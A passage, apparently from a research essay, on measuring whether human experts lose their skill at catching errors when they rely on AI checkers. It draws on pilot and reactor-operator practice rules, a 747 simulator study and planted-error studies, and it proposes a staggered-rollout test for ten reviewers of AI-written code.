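The experts changed their ratings in only 21% of judgments where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the experts had given their own ratings before they saw the AI's. An expert who rated a video correctly should keep that rating after seeing a wrong AI score, so a low revision rate on planted errors may be a good sign. A low rate is more worrying where the AI was right and the expert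 was wrong.

A single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary, whereas Gan and Gan ask for independent judging. This probably matters little for the main result, because the experts distinguished planted errors from correct scores about equally well when Dong and colleagues used the experts' own first-round ratings as the answer key.

EduPanel measures whether experts catch an AI's errors while they are using it. This tests their willingness to disagree with the AI, which an unaided test does not measure. But EduPanel is not a withdrawal test, because its only unaided round came before the experts had seen the AI. It would have needed a third round without the AI, and a second group that rated all three rounds without it.

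### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Some licensed professions already require experts to practise and take tests away from live work. A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days, according to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. Pilots can do these in an approved simulator. Those who fall short must make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and the check pilot must certify that they are proficient.

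The rules for nuclear reactor operators in the eCFR are stricter. An operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a shift only if the operator carries out the duties of a licensed position and is responsible for them. Operators also take a written examination and an annual operating test. They rehearse events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. Usually, only a simulator can safely provide such events.

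Gan and Gan suggest that employers copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors reviewers must be able to catch, whereas the reactor rules base it on hours.

Counting activity can miss the skill that matters. The pilot rule counts takeoffs and landings without mentioning automation, so a pilot could satisfy it with very little flying by hand. Gan and Gan report that three years after the US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying, a government auditor found that the regulator could not easily tell how often pilots did it. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted how well they flew manually better than total experience did. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of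 airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) likewise found that practice and training made a significant difference among 57 pilots flying a simulated approach and landing. An employer should therefore record how much unaided checking each reviewer does rather than rely on seniority.

### Switching off the alarms in a simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the closest thing to a planted-error test of experts without their usual help. The researchers tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied the amount of automation and scored the pilots on whether they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude.

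Their hand-eye skills held up well. Flying the arrival by hand from the basic instruments, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses, compared with none on autopilot. Their navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. All of them had been trained to navigate this way, but none had practised it recently.

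Casner and colleagues then planted three instrument failures, after disabling the system that would normally announce them. In 47 of the 48 cases, pilots said aloud that something was wrong. But with the faulty altimeter, only 69% looked at the other altimeters, and 75% strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. If the pilots had been scored only on noticing a problem, they would have received nearly full marks. It may be worth scoring reviewers on whether they can say what is wrong with an item and what to do about it, as well as on whether they object.

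Removing some of the automation was sometimes worse than removing more. During the aborted landing, pilots steering by hand missed 12 of 32 speed targets when the automatic throttle and on-screen guidance were still running, but 2 of 32 when both were off. A reviewer who loses one of two tools might likewise do worse than one who loses both, so researchers can't assume that a partial outage does less harm than a full one.

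The study is weaker evidence that automation caused the problems, because it had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. All the pilots had once learned navigation skills, so Casner and colleagues infer that they had forgotten them. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). This correlation fits the idea that people keep a skill by closely following what the automation does, but it could also arise if some pilots were less attentive in general.

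### A test for ten reviewers of AI-written code

Suppose a company has ten people who review AI-written code and is about to buy a checker. It randomly assigns five to an early group, which gets the checker at once, and five to a late group, which gets it about seven months later. Until then, the late group serves as a never-assisted control. This is the staggered rollout described earlier, but smaller and with individuals in place of teams.

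The company needs six sets of 60 code changes. Two senior programmers who are not taking part verify every change, then plant one error in each of 20 changes per set. They leave the other 40 sound because sound cases make d′ more precise and faulty changes are a minority in normal work.

| When | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checker arrives | 60 changes alone | 60 changes alone |
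| Month 3 | 60 changes alone, then back to the checker | 60 changes alone |
| Month 6, last day with the checker | 60 changes with the checker | The same 60 alone |
| Next day | 60 changes alone | 60 changes alone |
| Two weeks later | 60 changes alone | 60 changes alone |
| Four weeks later | 60 changes alone, then the checker returns | 60 changes alone, then the checker arrives |

Five of the six sessions are unaided for everyone. Five case sets rotate through them, so within each group every set appears exactly once in every session. Reviewers have to agree not to discuss the changes, because their colleagues will see the same ones at different times. On the last day with the checker, everyone reviews the sixth set. Comparing the two groups' results on that set shows how much the checker helps, and the company can also run the checker alone on the same changes.

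The gap between the groups on the day after removal, adjusted for their baselines, estimates dependence. The last two sessions show whether the gap closes. Nobody sees their results until the end, which slows relearning during the test. The company can then go through the missed errors with everyone as training.

The early group still reviews live code during its four weeks without the checker. A colleague who has the checker reviews each change again before release and sends corrections to the programmer, not to the first reviewer. The late group's live code can get the same second review from the first month, so the experiment doesn't leave that code's users worse off.

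#### Choosing the errors

Test scores can depend on which errors are planted. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short Python functions, and the share they caught ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. The hardest to catch were in code that looked sound but broke an industry convention, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days. Human reviewers may perform differently from AI reviewers, but the company should use the same mix of errors in every set and include bugs that take knowledge of its own business to catch.

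The test should also plant the kinds of errors that AI makes. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-written code had more high-risk security weaknesses, leftover debugging and unused code, while human code had more problems that make it hard to maintain. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that studies most often report code that does the wrong thing or is unstable. Each kind of error should range from subtle to obvious, because the test can't show a decline if everyone catches every error or nobody catches any. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors across this range in scientific papers, and AI systems generally caught more of the blatant ones.

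The company should also score false alarms carefully. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), an experiment in which people wrote tests to find seeded bugs, researchers ran every test on a clean copy of the program and inspected by hand the 158 that failed. The company should likewise inspect objections to changes it believes are sound, because a reviewer may have found a real bug that the senior programmers overlooked.

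#### What ten people can show

If each change takes five minutes, the six sessions take 30 hours per reviewer, yet the test could detect only a very large drop in the catch rate. If reviewers normally catch 50% of planted errors with 5% false alarms, the early group's catch rate on the first day without the checker would have to fall to about 13% for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Averaging the three sessions after removal would make a fall to about 18% detectable with the same probability. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that losing the checker affects everyone equally.

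The test is better at comparing the group with a fixed standard. Five reviewers together judge 100 faulty and 200 sound changes in a session, which measures their combined d′ to within about 0.2, again if the reviewers are similar. The company would know whether they catch closer to half of the errors or nine in ten, which may be enough to plan for an outage. Twenty errors per person are too few to decide which individuals need supervision. To estimate moderate dependence, several companies would have to run the same protocol and combine their results.

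### Where planted errors fall short

Planted errors can test only for the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made only of inserted mistakes would not have revealed that weakness. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

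Researchers tend to plant errors they can prove are wrong, which leaves out some of the most dangerous ones. Dong and colleagues dropped planted errors that experts could not verify from the video, but one video contained a real mistake of that kind, placing DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted it when rating alone, while the AI judge caught it. A software company can partly fill this gap with bugs that its reviewers once approved and that later caused trouble, though this still leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

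Reviewers may also learn to recognise test items. A planted bug can look out of place in tidy code, and someone who knows that each faulty change contains exactly one error can stop reading after finding it. They might also look up the original code in the company's records. Practice can also become too specific. The pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better on the planted failures, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones. Using new errors from several writers, putting two errors in some changes, and blocking access to old versions would help.

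People may read differently when a test contains many more errors than usual. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more figures in a draft when its instructions stated a higher error rate. People might do the same if they expect a third of the changes to be faulty instead of the one in twenty they see in daily work. d′ corrects for a greater readiness to object but not for more careful reading. In the same experiment, the AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine, so extra effort alone can greatly raise a score.

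Reviewers may concentrate harder in test sessions because they know someone is scoring them, or they may hurry because nothing depends on their answers. To check for these effects, the company could hide a few planted errors in the normal queue and compare catch rates there with those in the test sessions. Someone would then have to make sure every planted error was removed before release, which brings back a little of the risk that testing outside live work was meant to avoid.
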